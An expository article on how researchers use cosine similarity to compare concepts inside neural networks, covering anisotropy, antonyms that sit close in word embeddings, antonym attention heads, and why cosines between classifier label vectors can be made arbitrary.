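# Cosine similarity in interpretability, and related concepts that do not sit close together

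## What cosine closeness is taken to show

Cosine similarity is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two vectors (lists of numbers of equal length) point in the same direction. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies what goes on inside neural networks, use it to compare concepts. They find a vector for each concept in a network, compute the cosine between them, and often read a high value as a sign that the concepts are related. *Semantics at an Angle* (You, 2025) traces this practice, which predates interpretability, to document retrieval in the 1970s. It later spread to word vectors and then to the training of models that match texts with images.

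Concepts can be related in many ways besides resemblance. A key and its lock, for example, are related but not alike.

### Vectors and angles

An embedding is a vector that a trained model assigns to a word, item or text. Word embeddings rest on the distributional hypothesis that words occurring in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, date this hypothesis to the 1950s. A list of how often every other word appears within four words of *cherry* is already a crude embedding of *cherry*. Newer methods learn shorter vectors from the same kind of evidence.

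A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector for each, called an embedding. Each layer in turn updates these vectors with information from the surrounding text. An activation is the vector the network computes at one layer for one piece of input. According to *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (Luisto, 2025), an activation has 768 numbers in the small model BERT-base and 4,096 in the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA. At the output, the model scores each possible next token using another vector, that token's unembedding. Many classifiers score their labels the same way.

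The score is a dot product: multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results. For u = (3, 4) and v = (4, 3) the dot product is 3×4 + 4×3 = 24. Cosine similarity divides this by the product of the two lengths:

cos(u, v) = u·v / (|u| |v|)

The vectors u = (3, 4) and v = (4, 3) both have length 5 and their dot product is 24, so their cosine is 24/25 = 0.96, an angle of about 16 degrees. The cosine of u is 0 with (−4, 3), which is at a right angle to it, and −1 with (−3, −4), which points the opposite way. Doubling v to (8, 6) doubles both the dot product and the length of v, so the cosine stays at 0.96.

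Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the vectors' lengths so that length doesn't affect the result. Jurafsky and Martin explain that frequent words have longer count vectors, so a raw dot product would be higher for them regardless of meaning. Using Wikipedia counts for three context words (*pie*, *data* and *computer*), they get a cosine of 0.996 between *digital* and *information* and 0.018 between *cherry* and *information*. But length can also carry information that cosine discards, such as how informative a word is or how confident a model is in its prediction (You).

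### Where interpretability relies on angles

A concept direction is a direction in activation space that researchers take to stand for a concept. One way to find it is with a probe, a simple classifier trained on activations to detect a property, such as whether a sentence is true. A linear probe takes the dot product of the activation with a weight vector, adds a constant and checks the sign, so the weight vector is itself a direction. A high cosine between two probes' weight vectors might suggest that the probes detect the same feature, and a low cosine that the network represents the two properties separately. However, *Line of Sight* (2025), a study of models that process both images and text, points out that probes can pick up features that have no effect on what the model does.

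Researchers test for such effects by steering, which means adding a vector to the activations during a run and seeing how the output changes. They usually build the vector by subtracting the mean activation on examples without some property from the mean on examples with it. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) uses the cosine between this vector and the activation difference for each pair of examples to measure how well one vector represents them all. Cosines also seem to predict side effects. If u and v have length 1, adding α times u to an activation changes its reading along v by α × cos(u, v). With α = 10 and a cosine of 0.3, the reading along v goes up by 3. This calculation is exact at the layer where researchers add the vector, but later layers are nonlinear, so it doesn't guarantee how the output text will change.

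The third tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a few active entries of a large dictionary of directions. Each entry is called a latent, or in many papers a feature, and the vector it adds when active is its decoder direction. The rebuilt activation is f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … plus a constant, where d₁ is the decoder direction of latent 1 and f₁ is its strength, and nearly all the strengths are zero. The website Neuronpedia has a page for each latent. Latent 522 of one SAE for layer 7 of GPT-2 small has the machine-written label "references to concepts of opposites or opposing positions", and most strongly promotes tokens such as *sides*, *sexes* and *halves*. Its page also has a panel headed "Top Features by Cosine Similarity", and a visitor will naturally take the features listed there to be related concepts. Some overlap between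 directions is unavoidable whatever the latents stand for, because this SAE has 24,576 latents for activations of 768 numbers, and at most 768 directions in such a space can all be at right angles to one another.

### Kinds of relation

Psychologists and linguists distinguish similarity from relatedness, also called association. A cup is similar to a mug but only related to coffee, since people drink coffee from cups but the two share almost no properties. Hill, Reichart and Korhonen (2014) built *SimLex-999*, a set of word pairs, to separate the two relations after finding that WordSim-353, the most popular benchmark for "similarity", rated coffee and cup as more similar than car and train. The relations do overlap. Across pairs that people produce in free association, association strength had a rank correlation of 0.65 with closeness in WordNet, a taxonomy of word meanings. But over 10%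 of these pairs, including *refrigerator* and *food*, scored below 0.25 for similarity on a scale from 0 to 1.

The number of surrounding words used in training can determine which relation an embedding captures. Jurafsky and Martin describe an experiment by Levy and Goldberg in which the nearest neighbours of *Hogwarts* were other fictional schools, such as *Sunnydale*, when training used two words on either side, but *Dumbledore* and *Malfoy* when it used five.

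Opposites such as hot and cold are alike in nearly everything except their position on a scale, and people's intuitions differ on whether that makes them similar. Raters for WordSim-353 had instructions to count antonyms as similar. Complementary things, such as a lock and a key, go together because each supplies what the other lacks. Signed relations can be positive or negative, as when two people are friends or enemies, or two words are synonyms or antonyms. Enemies are much more strongly related than strangers, but a scale that runs only from "unrelated" to "similar" can't represent their relation.

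Causal influence has a direction: rain wets the street, but a wet street does not bring rain. Cosine similarity cannot show this direction, whatever the model, because cos(u, v) always equals cos(v, u). Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, found the same limit with mathematical concepts, where definitions determine which concept includes which (every field is a ring, but not every ring is a field). For each concept, Gangloff averaged a language model's activations over texts about it and subtracted the average over all concepts. The resulting vectors reflected how far apart two structures lie in the graph of inclusions, but not which one includes the other. The model did represent something of this order, since a probe on its activations could classify whether a given object was an instance of a given structure. Plain word statistics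 from the same texts captured the distances at least as well as the concept vectors did, which suggests that the closeness largely reflects shared subject matter.

### Four inferences

When researchers move from angles to meanings, they tend to rely on one of four inferences:

1. Close vectors mean related concepts.
2. Related concepts have close vectors.
3. A right angle means independence.
4. Opposite directions mean opposite meanings.

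Related concepts can have low cosine similarity even if every pair with high similarity is related. Suppose a model places *cup* at (1, 0), *mug* at (5, 1), *coffee* at (0, 1) and *tea* at (1, 5). Cup and mug have a cosine of 0.98, as do coffee and tea, while every other pair is below 0.4. In this example, every pair with a cosine above 0.9 is related, but cup and coffee are also related and have a cosine of 0.

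Both can fail in real networks. *Lost in State Space* (2026) ran ten sentences on unconnected topics, including cats, quantum mechanics and pizza, through Mamba, a language model that compresses its input into a running state. The final states had a mean cosine of 0.9999. Averaging the same model's token outputs instead gave a mean of 0.453 with plenty of variation, so the extreme closeness came from the choice of vector, not from the sentences.

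Vectors that serve the same concept can also have low cosine similarity. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes steering vectors trained to make a model treat a codename such as "City 12345" as standing for a real thing, in this case London. An obvious candidate for such a vector, the activations for the real thing minus those for the codename, works well in early layers, but the learned vectors had very low cosines with it. Vectors learned with different random seeds also had low cosines with one another. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2022) reports a milder case, which involves word frequency. It compares pairs of sentences that use the same word. For the most frequent words, human judges found the same meaning in 54% of pairs, while a cosine threshold on BERT's vectors found it in 25%.

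*Epistemology of Generative AI* (2026) infers independence from right angles, describing almost all pairs of vectors in a high-dimensional space as "semantically independent by default". *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) offers some support, finding that unrelated concepts tend to have nearly perpendicular unembedding vectors in LLaMA-2. But it also warns that the training objective does not determine ordinary angles, and for some classifiers there is a proof that the cosines can be arbitrary. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) instead measures angles with the causal inner product, which replaces u·v with uᵀΣ⁻¹v, where Σ is the covariance of the unembedding vectors. It treats values near zero as a sign that two concepts can vary separately.

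Luisto computed the cosines between all pairs of input embeddings in a range of common models and reports that values near −1 seem to be "unheard of". The models' vocabularies contain many antonyms, so opposite words evidently do not get opposite input embeddings. Nearly opposite pairs do occur among the decoder directions of SAEs, but this does not establish that their meanings are opposite.

### What chance produces

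A cosine means little unless we know what unrelated vectors would give. For two random unit vectors in d dimensions, we can rotate the axes so that the first vector lies along axis 1. The cosine is then the first coordinate of the second vector. The squares of that vector's d coordinates add up to 1, so by symmetry each square averages 1/d. The cosine itself averages zero, also by symmetry, so its standard deviation is 1/√d. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) calculates this as 0.051 for d = 384, or about 2.9 degrees either side of a right angle. For d = 2,048, the standard deviation is 0.022.

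Small cosines can therefore be significant. A cosine of 0.1 is an angle of 84 degrees, which is nearly perpendicular, but in 2,048 dimensions it is 4.5 standard deviations from the average for random vectors. Gangloff compared each concept's vector with the direction that most strongly makes the model write the concept's name. For emotions, the cosine averaged 0.06 in one model and 0.09 in another, several times the chance levels of 0.017 and 0.014. For most mathematical concepts, it was near chance.

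A list of nearest neighbours needs a stricter standard, because its entries are the largest of many cosines. Among 24,576 random directions in 768 dimensions, each direction's nearest neighbour would typically have a cosine of about 0.15 with it.

All this assumes that vectors spread evenly over all directions, but real activations are spread unevenly, which is called anisotropy. One source is a shared offset. Suppose every activation is the sum of a common vector of length 3 and an individual part of length 1, and the individual parts are random and perpendicular to the common vector. Any two activations will then have a cosine of about 0.9, whatever they encode. Subtracting the mean reduces the cosine to about zero, which is why Gangloff and many others do it.

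Measured values are often higher still. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) reports mean cosines between random activations of 0.86 to 0.99 for six representative language models. OPT-6.7B has a mean of 0.99 even though it takes 3,477 directions to account for 98% of the variance in its activations, which suggests that the high cosine comes from an offset the activations share. In Qwen3-8B, two directions account for the same percentage of the variance.

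That kind of crowding is the other source, and subtracting the mean does not remove it. If a few directions hold most of the variance, they also dominate every dot product. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) compared, across different tokens, the vectors that successive layers of a Llama model add to the activations. The mean cosine was close to zero, so there was hardly any offset. But the standard deviation was 0.033, about twice the 0.0156 that the formula gives for 4,096 dimensions, because the vectors cluster in roughly 500 to 800 of them. A cosine of −0.1 is therefore more than six standard deviations from zero by the formula but only about three by the measured spread. The study's baseline, the cosines between unmatched vectors from the same layers, is safer than the formula.

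Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, also tried removing the crowded directions in nineteen models that turn sentences into vectors. GPT-2 was the most crowded, with 41% of its variance in a single coordinate and a mean cosine of 0.996 between random sentences. In the nine models with crowded vectors, removing the top ten directions raised the rank correlation between cosine and the datasets' labels, most of them for similarity or paraphrase, from 0.324 to 0.417. Removing ten random directions changed very little. In the ten models with well-spread vectors, removing the top ten made cosine slightly worse, because those directions carried information about meaning.

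## Opposite words that sit close together in word embeddings

Word embeddings tend to place *hot* and *cold* close together, as well as many other opposites, because the words have much in common. Both describe temperature, and both go with words such as *water* and *weather*. Subtracting the mean doesn't remove this similarity, because it removes only what all of a model's vectors share. In GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, the nearest neighbours of *small* include *large* and *big* as well as *tiny* and *little*, according to *Antonym-Synonym Classification Based on New Sub-space Embeddings* (2019). For *east*, Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016), in *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, list *west*, *north* and *south* as the three nearest neighbours. Collecting synonyms by taking all pairs above some cosine similarity will therefore collect antonyms too.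 *Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) addresses this problem in a Turkish synonym graph with 15 million nodes.

### Why context brings opposites together

Training on context gives similar vectors to words that fit the same sentences. *A Hybrid Protocol for Large-Scale Semantic Dataset Generation in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) gives the example of "the water is hot" and "the water is cold", which have opposite meanings but differ only in the adjective.

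Opposites also often occur together in one sentence, as in "hot and cold water", so both words have *water* and much of the rest of the sentence in their contexts. Mohammad, Dorr and colleagues (2013), in *Computing Lexical Contrast*, measured co-occurrence and similarity of context in the British National Corpus, using 1,358 contrasting pairs from WordNet. They scored how often two words occur together within a window of five words, on a logarithmic scale where 0 means chance. Contrasting pairs averaged 1.47, synonyms 0.41 and random pairs 0.03. Their score for the similarity of two words' contexts averaged 0.064 for contrasting pairs, 0.056 for synonyms and 0.036 for random pairs. Contrasting pairs therefore had slightly more similar contexts than synonyms on average, but the difference is small compared with the spread within each group (a standard deviation of 0.071 for the contrasting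 pairs), so the score can't be used to tell whether a particular pair is contrasting or synonymous.

*On the Distinctive Co-occurrence Characteristics of Antonymy* (Cao, Yamada and Tokunaga, 2025) tested whether other related words share sentences as often as antonyms do. In 17.7 million sentences of American English, 97% of antonymous adjective pairs shared sentences significantly more often than chance, compared with 76% of synonyms and 36% of unrelated pairs. When antonymous adjectives shared a sentence, they were on average 14 words apart, compared with 17 for synonyms and 25 for unrelated adjectives.

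Opposites occur in somewhat different contexts. Nguyen, Schulte im Walde and Vu (2016) point out in *Integrating Distributional Lexical Contrast into Word Embeddings for Antonym-Synonym Distinction* that *conception* occurs with *formal* and its synonyms but not with *informal*, while *rumor* does the reverse and *issue* occurs with both. People can use such clues. In an experiment by Charles and Miller that Mohammad and colleagues describe, most people who saw a sentence with a missing adjective did not confuse the missing word with its opposite.

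### The shared part and the difference

Suppose that the vector for *hot* is a = c + d and the vector for *cold* is b = c − d. Here c is the part that the two vectors share, and d is the part that separates them. For *formal* and *informal*, contexts such as *issue* would contribute to c, and contexts such as *conception* and *rumor* to d. If c is at right angles to d, then c·d = 0, and so:

a·b = (c + d)·(c − d) = |c|² − |d|²

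|a|² = |b|² = |c|² + |d|²

cos(a, b) = (|c|² − |d|²) / (|c|² + |d|²)

Suppose two opposite words have the vectors c + d and c − d, where c is what they share and d, which is perpendicular to c, is how they differ. If |c| = 3 and |d| = 1, the vectors could be (3, 1) and (3, −1), and their cosine is (9 − 1)/(9 + 1) = 0.8. Subtracting c from both leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), whose cosine is −1. The original cosine is negative only if d is longer than c.

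Linguists' definitions of opposites suggest that this will be rare. The linguist Alan Cruse, whom Mohammad and colleagues follow, observed that opposites tend to share many properties and differ noticeably along one dimension. A giant and a dwarf are both living beings that eat, walk and think, but they differ in height. If a word had ten equally weighted properties at right angles to one another, and its opposite differed only in the sign of one, their cosine would again be 0.8. *Detecting LLM Hallucinations via Embedding Cluster Geometry* (2026) similarly attributes what it calls the antonym paradox to antonyms sharing a semantic domain while opposing each other on a polarity axis.

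Subtracting the mean of the whole vocabulary is not enough to separate *hot* from *cold*, because that mean contains what all words share but not what only temperature words share. In the formula, suppose that c consists of a general part of squared length 5 and a temperature part of squared length 4, at right angles to each other. Subtracting the general part lowers the cosine from 0.8 to (4 − 1)/(4 + 1) = 0.6, so *hot* and *cold* are still close.

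But a cosine of −1 after subtracting c doesn't by itself show that two words are opposites. Any two vectors of equal length fit the formula if we define c as their midpoint and d as half their difference. Subtracting their midpoint would also make *sofa* and *couch* point in opposite directions. The test becomes informative when c comes from other words, such as the average of many temperature words' vectors. If *hot* and *scalding* then lie on one side and *cold* and *freezing* on the other, d tracks temperature. Axes built from many antonym pairs depend on this kind of regularity.

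### Synonyms and antonyms in five embedding models

*A visual observation on the geometry of UMAP projections* (Luisto, 2026) shows that cosine similarity does little to distinguish synonyms from antonyms. Luisto used the Stuttgart dataset, a large collection of synonym and antonym pairs divided into adjectives, nouns and verbs, with five embedding models: word2vec, GloVe, BERT's input embeddings, and OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and text-embedding-3-large. Their vectors range from 300 to 3,072 numbers. As controls, Luisto randomly re-paired the words from the antonym pairs and did the same with the synonym pairs.

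In the models for which Luisto plots the cosines, the distributions for antonyms and synonyms look very much alike. The distributions for the two sets of shuffled pairs also look very much like each other. Cosine similarity therefore shows that two words are related, but gives little indication of whether their meanings are similar or opposite.

Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, examined several layers of three language models. In the smallest, Pythia-70M, cosine similarity modestly separated synonyms from antonyms at the embedding layer but not in the middle or final layers. The distinction also nearly disappeared in GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, though a little of it returned in Llama's final layer. A shared offset may explain part of this loss. The models' activations still contain the information, since a linear probe can recognise antonym pairs from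 sentences that contain both words.

Luisto then trained classifiers on the difference between the two vectors of each pair, E₂ − E₁. The table gives their accuracy, in percent, when no word occurs in both the training and test pairs. UMAP is an algorithm designed to lay out high-dimensional points on a plane while keeping near neighbours together.

| Model | Logistic regression | Small neural network | Logistic regression after UMAP | Small neural network after UMAP |
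|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 49 | 65 | 76 | 91 |
| GloVe | 50 | 64 | 72 | 85 |
| BERT input embeddings | 47 | 70 | 86 | 93 |
| text-embedding-3-small | 52 | 80 | 90 | 93 |
| text-embedding-3-large | 52 | 85 | 91 | 97 |

Logistic regression, a linear classifier, did no better than guessing on the original difference vectors. Its accuracy is bound to be limited if the order of each pair is arbitrary. Writing (*hot*, *cold*) as (*cold*, *hot*) changes the difference vector from D to −D, but the words are still antonyms. Like a linear probe, the classifier computes w·D + k, with weights w and a constant k, and answers "antonym" if the result is positive. For the reversed pair it computes −w·D + k, so the two scores add up to 2k. If k is positive, at least one of the two scores is positive, so the classifier mislabels at least one order of every synonym pair. If k is negative, it mislabels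 at least one order of every antonym pair. With equal numbers of synonyms and antonyms, and both orders of each pair in the test, accuracy can't exceed 75%.

In practice, logistic regression will do worse than that. If the training data contain both orders equally often, the weights w and −w fit them equally well. The loss function is convex, so the average of w and −w, which is zero, fits at least as well as either. With zero weights, the classifier gives every pair the same answer, regardless of the word vectors.

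The method failed, but the embeddings may still contain the information needed to tell antonyms from synonyms. Suppose the differences between antonyms were always 2 or −2 along some direction, and those between synonyms 0.5 or −0.5. No single threshold on the difference would separate the two groups, but a threshold of 1 on its square would. The small neural network can learn functions of this kind, which may be why it did better. *Intuitive Contrasting Map for Antonym Embeddings* (2020) likewise found that a nonlinear map, trained on a small labelled sample, could separate synonyms from antonyms in word2vec, GloVe and FastText vectors.

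Pairs of opposites also vary in the dimension that separates them, such as temperature for *hot* and *cold* or height for *giant* and *dwarf*. Luisto cites a hypothesis by Xie and Zeng that the important dimensions vary greatly from one antonym pair to another. If so, a classifier would need many local boundaries, even with the order of the words fixed.

The scores after UMAP require more caution. Luisto first projected all the difference vectors onto the plane, including those of the test pairs and the shuffled controls. Luisto then removed the controls, grouped the remaining points into clusters, labelled each cluster by a vote among its training pairs, and gave that label to the test pairs in the cluster. The method is transductive, meaning it uses the structure of the whole test set and can't label new pairs one at a time. Luisto therefore does not claim that the scores are comparable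 with those of ordinary classifiers, the best of which reached an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of 0.89 on the same kind of split.

The shuffled controls may also have let the test labels influence the UMAP layout, even though UMAP itself receives no labels. Luisto made one set of controls from the words in antonym pairs and another from the words in synonym pairs, and these may have included the test words. The neural network's 85% without UMAP is therefore better evidence than its 97% with it.

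Luisto was mainly interested in the shape of the projection, a swirl in which each of the four sets of pairs forms a fairly thin strand. Luisto acknowledges that a single striking picture from many attempts could be a coincidence, but the swirl appeared in very different embedding models and under many UMAP settings. It disappeared when UMAP used cosine similarity instead of ordinary distance, which suggests that the length of the difference vectors matters as well as their direction. Luisto has no explanation for the shape.

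How the data is split also affects the results. The Stuttgart dataset's own split lets a word appear in both training and test pairs, as long as the pairs differ. With that split, the neural network scored 81% on the original word2vec differences, compared with 65% when no words overlapped. Much of the higher score probably came from recognising individual words.

### Embeddings trained on lists of opposites

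Researchers can also change the embeddings so that cosine similarity separates opposites. They need a list of known opposites, and the meaning of the angle between two word vectors then depends on the method.

*Polarity Inducing Latent Semantic Analysis* (Yih, Zweig and Platt, 2012) applies latent semantic analysis to a thesaurus. Latent semantic analysis is an older method that builds a table with a row for each document and a column for each word, then compresses the columns into shorter vectors. In this paper, each document is a thesaurus entry containing a word with its synonyms and antonyms. Ordinarily all these words would get positive numbers. With one entry for *acrimony* and another for *affection*, each listing the other word as an antonym, the columns for both words would be (1, 1), and their cosine would be 1.

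They gave antonyms a minus sign. In the entry for *acrimony*, its synonym *rancor* gets 1, but *goodwill* and *affection* get −1. The entry for *affection* has the signs reversed. The column for *acrimony* is now (1, −1) and the column for *affection* is (−1, 1), so their cosine is −1. Compression approximately preserves these angles.

The signs also changed what a low cosine means. Without them, the word least similar to *considered* was *ready-made-meal*, which is unrelated to it. With them, the least similar words included *fortuitous* and *unpremeditated*, which are opposites of *considered*. The least similar words typically had cosines between −0.7 and −1.

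The method had extensive supervision because the thesaurus contained 125,724 pairs of antonyms. Yih and colleagues tested it on 950 questions from the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), a US test for admission to graduate study. Each question requires choosing, from five words, the one most nearly opposite to a given word. The method reached an F1 score of 0.77, compared with 0.70 for the best earlier method and 0.59 for looking up antonyms directly in the same thesaurus. The signed table without compression reached only 0.60, so most of the gain over a simple lookup came from compression, presumably because it connects words through chains of synonyms and antonyms across many entries. Further training on 20,517 antonym pairs raised the score to 0.80.

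Yih and colleagues used Wikipedia for words missing from the thesaurus, but *hot* and *cold* had similar contexts there too. They argued that an affine map, which multiplies a vector by a matrix and adds a constant, cannot "tear space" to send such neighbours to opposite poles. Subtracting c is in fact an affine map that does this for one pair, but c differs between temperature words and price words, and one map would have to serve the entire vocabulary. They instead found a word's ten nearest neighbours that were in the thesaurus and averaged three that had positive cosines with one another. For *sweltering*, this keeps *hot*, *burning* and *scorching* and leaves out *cold*. The method let the system attempt 75 more questions, of which it answered 33 correctly.

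Nguyen and colleagues trained their model on a web corpus of 14.5 billion tokens and added a term to the usual training objective to favour high cosines between synonyms and low cosines between antonyms. The term applies separately to each context a word occurs in. They took 363,309 synonym pairs and 38,423 antonym pairs from WordNet and the online dictionary Wordnik.

To test the vectors, they ranked synonym and antonym pairs by cosine and measured how well the ranking separated synonyms from antonyms, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score rose from 0.64 to 0.90 for adjectives, from 0.65 to 0.81 for verbs and from 0.66 to 0.72 for nouns. Some of the test pairs may have been in the training lists, so these gains may not fully carry over to unfamiliar pairs. The vectors' rank correlation with human similarity judgements in SimLex-999 also rose, from 0.38 to 0.59.

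Counter-fitting, a method from Mrkšić and colleagues, adjusts trained embeddings in less than two minutes on a laptop. It minimises the sum of three penalties. Each antonym pair adds max(0, cos), so a pair with a cosine of 0.8 adds 0.8 and a pair at a right angle or more adds nothing. Each synonym pair adds 1 − cos. The third penalty applies when a word moves away from its original neighbours, which helps preserve the information the embeddings captured from text.

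Mrkšić and colleagues used 12,802 antonym pairs and 31,828 synonym pairs from WordNet and a database of paraphrases. Counter-fitting raised the correlation with SimLex-999 from 0.41 to 0.58 for GloVe vectors, and from 0.69 to 0.74 for vectors already specialised for similarity. WordNet's antonyms alone raised GloVe's correlation to 0.52, so much of the improvement came from separating opposites. The neighbours of *east* became *eastward*, *eastern* and *easterly*. Five of eight large errors that the method fixed involved pairs that were not on the lists, such as *happiness* and *luck*.

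Counter-fitting stops pushing antonyms apart once they are at a right angle, so they can have the same cosine as unrelated words. A cosine of zero between *cheap* and *expensive* would therefore be poor evidence that they are independent. In the vectors of Yih and colleagues, opposites have negative cosines and unrelated words have cosines near zero, much like negative and missing links in a signed graph. *Semantic Specialisation of Distributional Word Vector Spaces using Monolingual and Cross-Lingual Constraints* (2017) later refined counter-fitting with a method called Attract-Repel, which takes other word vectors into account when it moves a pair.

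The antonym lists can also include words that are not true opposites. Mrkšić and colleagues treated *Chinese* and *Indian* as antonyms to help a restaurant booking system tell requests apart, since a diner who wants one kind of food should not get the other. The system scored 72.5 at tracking what users wanted when it used dictionaries of similar words built from GloVe vectors, and 73.4 after the vectors were counter-fitted. But the angle between *Chinese* and *Indian* in the counter-fitted vectors reflects the needs of a booking system, so we can learn little from it about what the words mean.

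### Antonym heads

A language model can produce a word's opposite even if the vectors for the two words don't point in opposite directions. An attention head is a component that moves information between tokens. One set of weights determines which tokens the information comes from, and another, the output-value (OV) matrix, transforms it. In an antonym head, the OV matrix turns a word's vector into one that makes the model more likely to output the opposite word, such as *cold* for *hot* or *south* for *north*.

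To see how a matrix could do this, consider its eigenvalues. If Mv = λv for a matrix M and a nonzero vector v, then v is an eigenvector and λ is its eigenvalue. An eigenvalue of 2 doubles the vector, and an eigenvalue of −1 reverses it without changing its length. A complex eigenvalue involves a rotation. Now suppose that a matrix has eigenvalue 1 for the shared part c and −1 for the difference d. Then:

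M(c + d) = c − d

The matrix turns *hot* into *cold* by reversing only d. With the earlier numbers, it turns (3, 1) into (3, −1), and these two vectors still have a cosine similarity of 0.8.

Negative eigenvalues are not enough to identify an antonym head, because the head must also leave c unreversed. Suppose the model scores *hot* and *cold* by taking dot products with (3, 1) and (3, −1), and unrelated words score about 0. The output (3, −1) gives 8 for *hot* and 10 for *cold*, so *cold* scores highest. If the matrix reversed c as well, the output would be (−3, −1), with scores of −10 for *hot* and −8 for *cold*. *Cold* would still score higher than *hot*, but unrelated words would score higher than both, so the head would suppress the whole topic of temperature.

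The clearest examples come from Pythia, a family of open language models from EleutherAI. The search for antonym heads used 54 pairs of opposites. For each head, it took each word's vector after the model's first block, multiplied it by the head's OV matrix and then by the unembeddings, and so got the head's score for each of the 108 words as output. For the best head in Pythia-1b, the top-scoring word was the listed opposite for a little over 60% of the inputs. Some of the misses were reasonable, such as *soft* for *loud*, where the list had *quiet*.

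Eleven of the 13 models examined, which ranged from 70 million to 3 billion parameters, appear to contain antonym heads. In the two exceptions, Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m, the best-scoring heads promote words of the same category without preferring opposites. A similar head in Pythia-1b maps *north* to *north*, *south*, *east* and *west*.

The largest eigenvalues of the antonym heads are mostly negative with almost no imaginary part, and in Pythia-1b their magnitude is close to 1. Random heads and the category head in Pythia-1b lack this pattern. The pattern fits the idea that the antonym heads reverse certain directions, but attempts to isolate and manipulate those directions were inconclusive. The heads also seem to convert vectors from the form the model uses for input words to the one it uses for output words. An eigenvalue compares a vector before and after the matrix acts on it, so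 it is hard to interpret if the same direction means something different after the conversion.

Negative eigenvalues also have other explanations. According to *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024), researchers use positive real eigenvalues to detect heads that copy tokens, and some other heads suppress copying. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) interprets a dominant negative eigenvalue in a small model as suppression. One antonym head in Pythia-2.8b seems to lower the score of the input word and raise the score of its opposite.

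*On attention heads and bilinear forms* (2026) examined the weight matrices that determine where heads attend, in 9,512 heads from 14 models. Exactly half of the nonzero eigenvalues of every matrix's symmetric part were negative, and the paper proves that this follows algebraically from how models build these matrices. The result does not apply to OV matrices, but it is a reason to compare any count of negative eigenvalues with a baseline.

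Tests on four models provide some causal evidence too. They removed one head at a time, by replacing its output with its average, to measure how much it contributed to predicting the second word of each pair in a list of opposites. The head with the best score based on its weights generally contributed a lot, and in two of the models it contributed the most. So these heads help produce opposites in such lists, though other heads are also involved.

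It is less clear what these heads do in ordinary text. *Successor Heads* (2023) studied heads that map *Monday* to *Tuesday* or *first* to *second*, and found that one of them behaved in four distinct ways in natural text. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) studied heads in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 and similarly report that what a head does across all kinds of text rarely matches what a narrow task suggests.

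*HeadVis* also describes an attention head that turns closeness into opposition. In the activations that the head reads, countries and their own cities have a mean cosine of 0.17. After the head's weights transform them, the mean is −0.47, while it is close to zero for countries and foreign cities. A country and its capital are not opposites in meaning, but the negative cosine is useful because it makes the head attend to cities that do not belong. In 98% of 185 sentences that wrongly listed a foreign city among a country's cities, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the others.

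Interventions suggest that models can separate the operation "find the opposite" from the word it applies to. A review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study of the same Haiku model, reports that researchers replaced the antonym operation with a synonym operation and, separately, the word *small* with *hot*. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson found in *Causality ≠ Invariance* that the heads that drive performance on tasks such as giving antonyms are mostly different from the heads that represent the task in the same way across prompts. So when representations of "antonym" in different prompts are highly similar, the similarity may not come from the heads that produce the answer.

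## Identical classifiers whose label vectors have opposite cosines

Subtracting the part that two word vectors share can make them point in opposite directions, as it did with *hot* and *cold* in the last section. In a softmax classifier, subtracting the same vector from every label's vector (its unembedding) doesn't change the outputs. *Why not to use Cosine Similarity between Label Representations* (Nielsen, 2026) proves that this freedom is enough to make the cosine between any two distinct unembeddings either −1 or 1. The resulting classifiers give the same probabilities as the original for every input. The theorem covers most image classifiers and language models, whose labels are the possible next tokens.

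### Adding one vector to every label

A softmax classifier turns an input x into a final activation f. It scores each label y by the dot product of f with the label's unembedding g_y, and turns the scores into probabilities:

P(y | x) = exp(f·g_y) / Σ exp(f·g_j)

The sum runs over all labels j. Adding the same vector t to every unembedding changes the score of label y from f·g_y to f·g_y + f·t, which multiplies its exponential by exp(f·t). This factor is the same for every label, so it cancels from the numerator and denominator. This holds for every f, so the shift leaves all probabilities unchanged for all inputs.

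Suppose the two labels have the unembeddings u = (1, 0.5) and v = (0.5, 1), whose cosine is 0.8. Adding t = −(u + v)/2 = (−0.75, −0.75) to both subtracts their midpoint and leaves (u − v)/2 and −(u − v)/2. These point in opposite directions for any distinct u and v, so their cosine is −1. Adding t = −u + (v − u)/2 = (−1.25, −0.25) instead turns u into (v − u)/2 and v into 3(v − u)/2, which point in the same direction and so have a cosine of 1.

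| Vector added | u becomes | v becomes | Cosine | Scores for f = (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | (1, 0.5) | (0.5, 1) | 0.8 | 2.5 and 2 |
| (−0.75, −0.75) | (0.25, −0.25) | (−0.25, 0.25) | −1 | 0.25 and −0.25 |
| (−1.25, −0.25) | (−0.25, 0.25) | (−0.75, 0.75) | 1 | −0.25 and −0.75 |

The first label leads by 0.5 in every row. If there are no other labels, it has a probability of 62% each time.

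The cosine of two vectors depends on the angle between their tips as seen from the origin. Adding the same vector t to every vector has the same effect as moving the origin by −t. If the origin is on the line through the two tips, the cosine is −1 when the origin is between them and 1 when it is beyond either one. In two or more dimensions, other positions of the origin give every angle in between, so we can choose t to give any one pair whatever cosine we like from −1 to 1. We can't set the cosines of all pairs independently, because the same t applies to the whole vocabulary.

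### Centring and equal lengths

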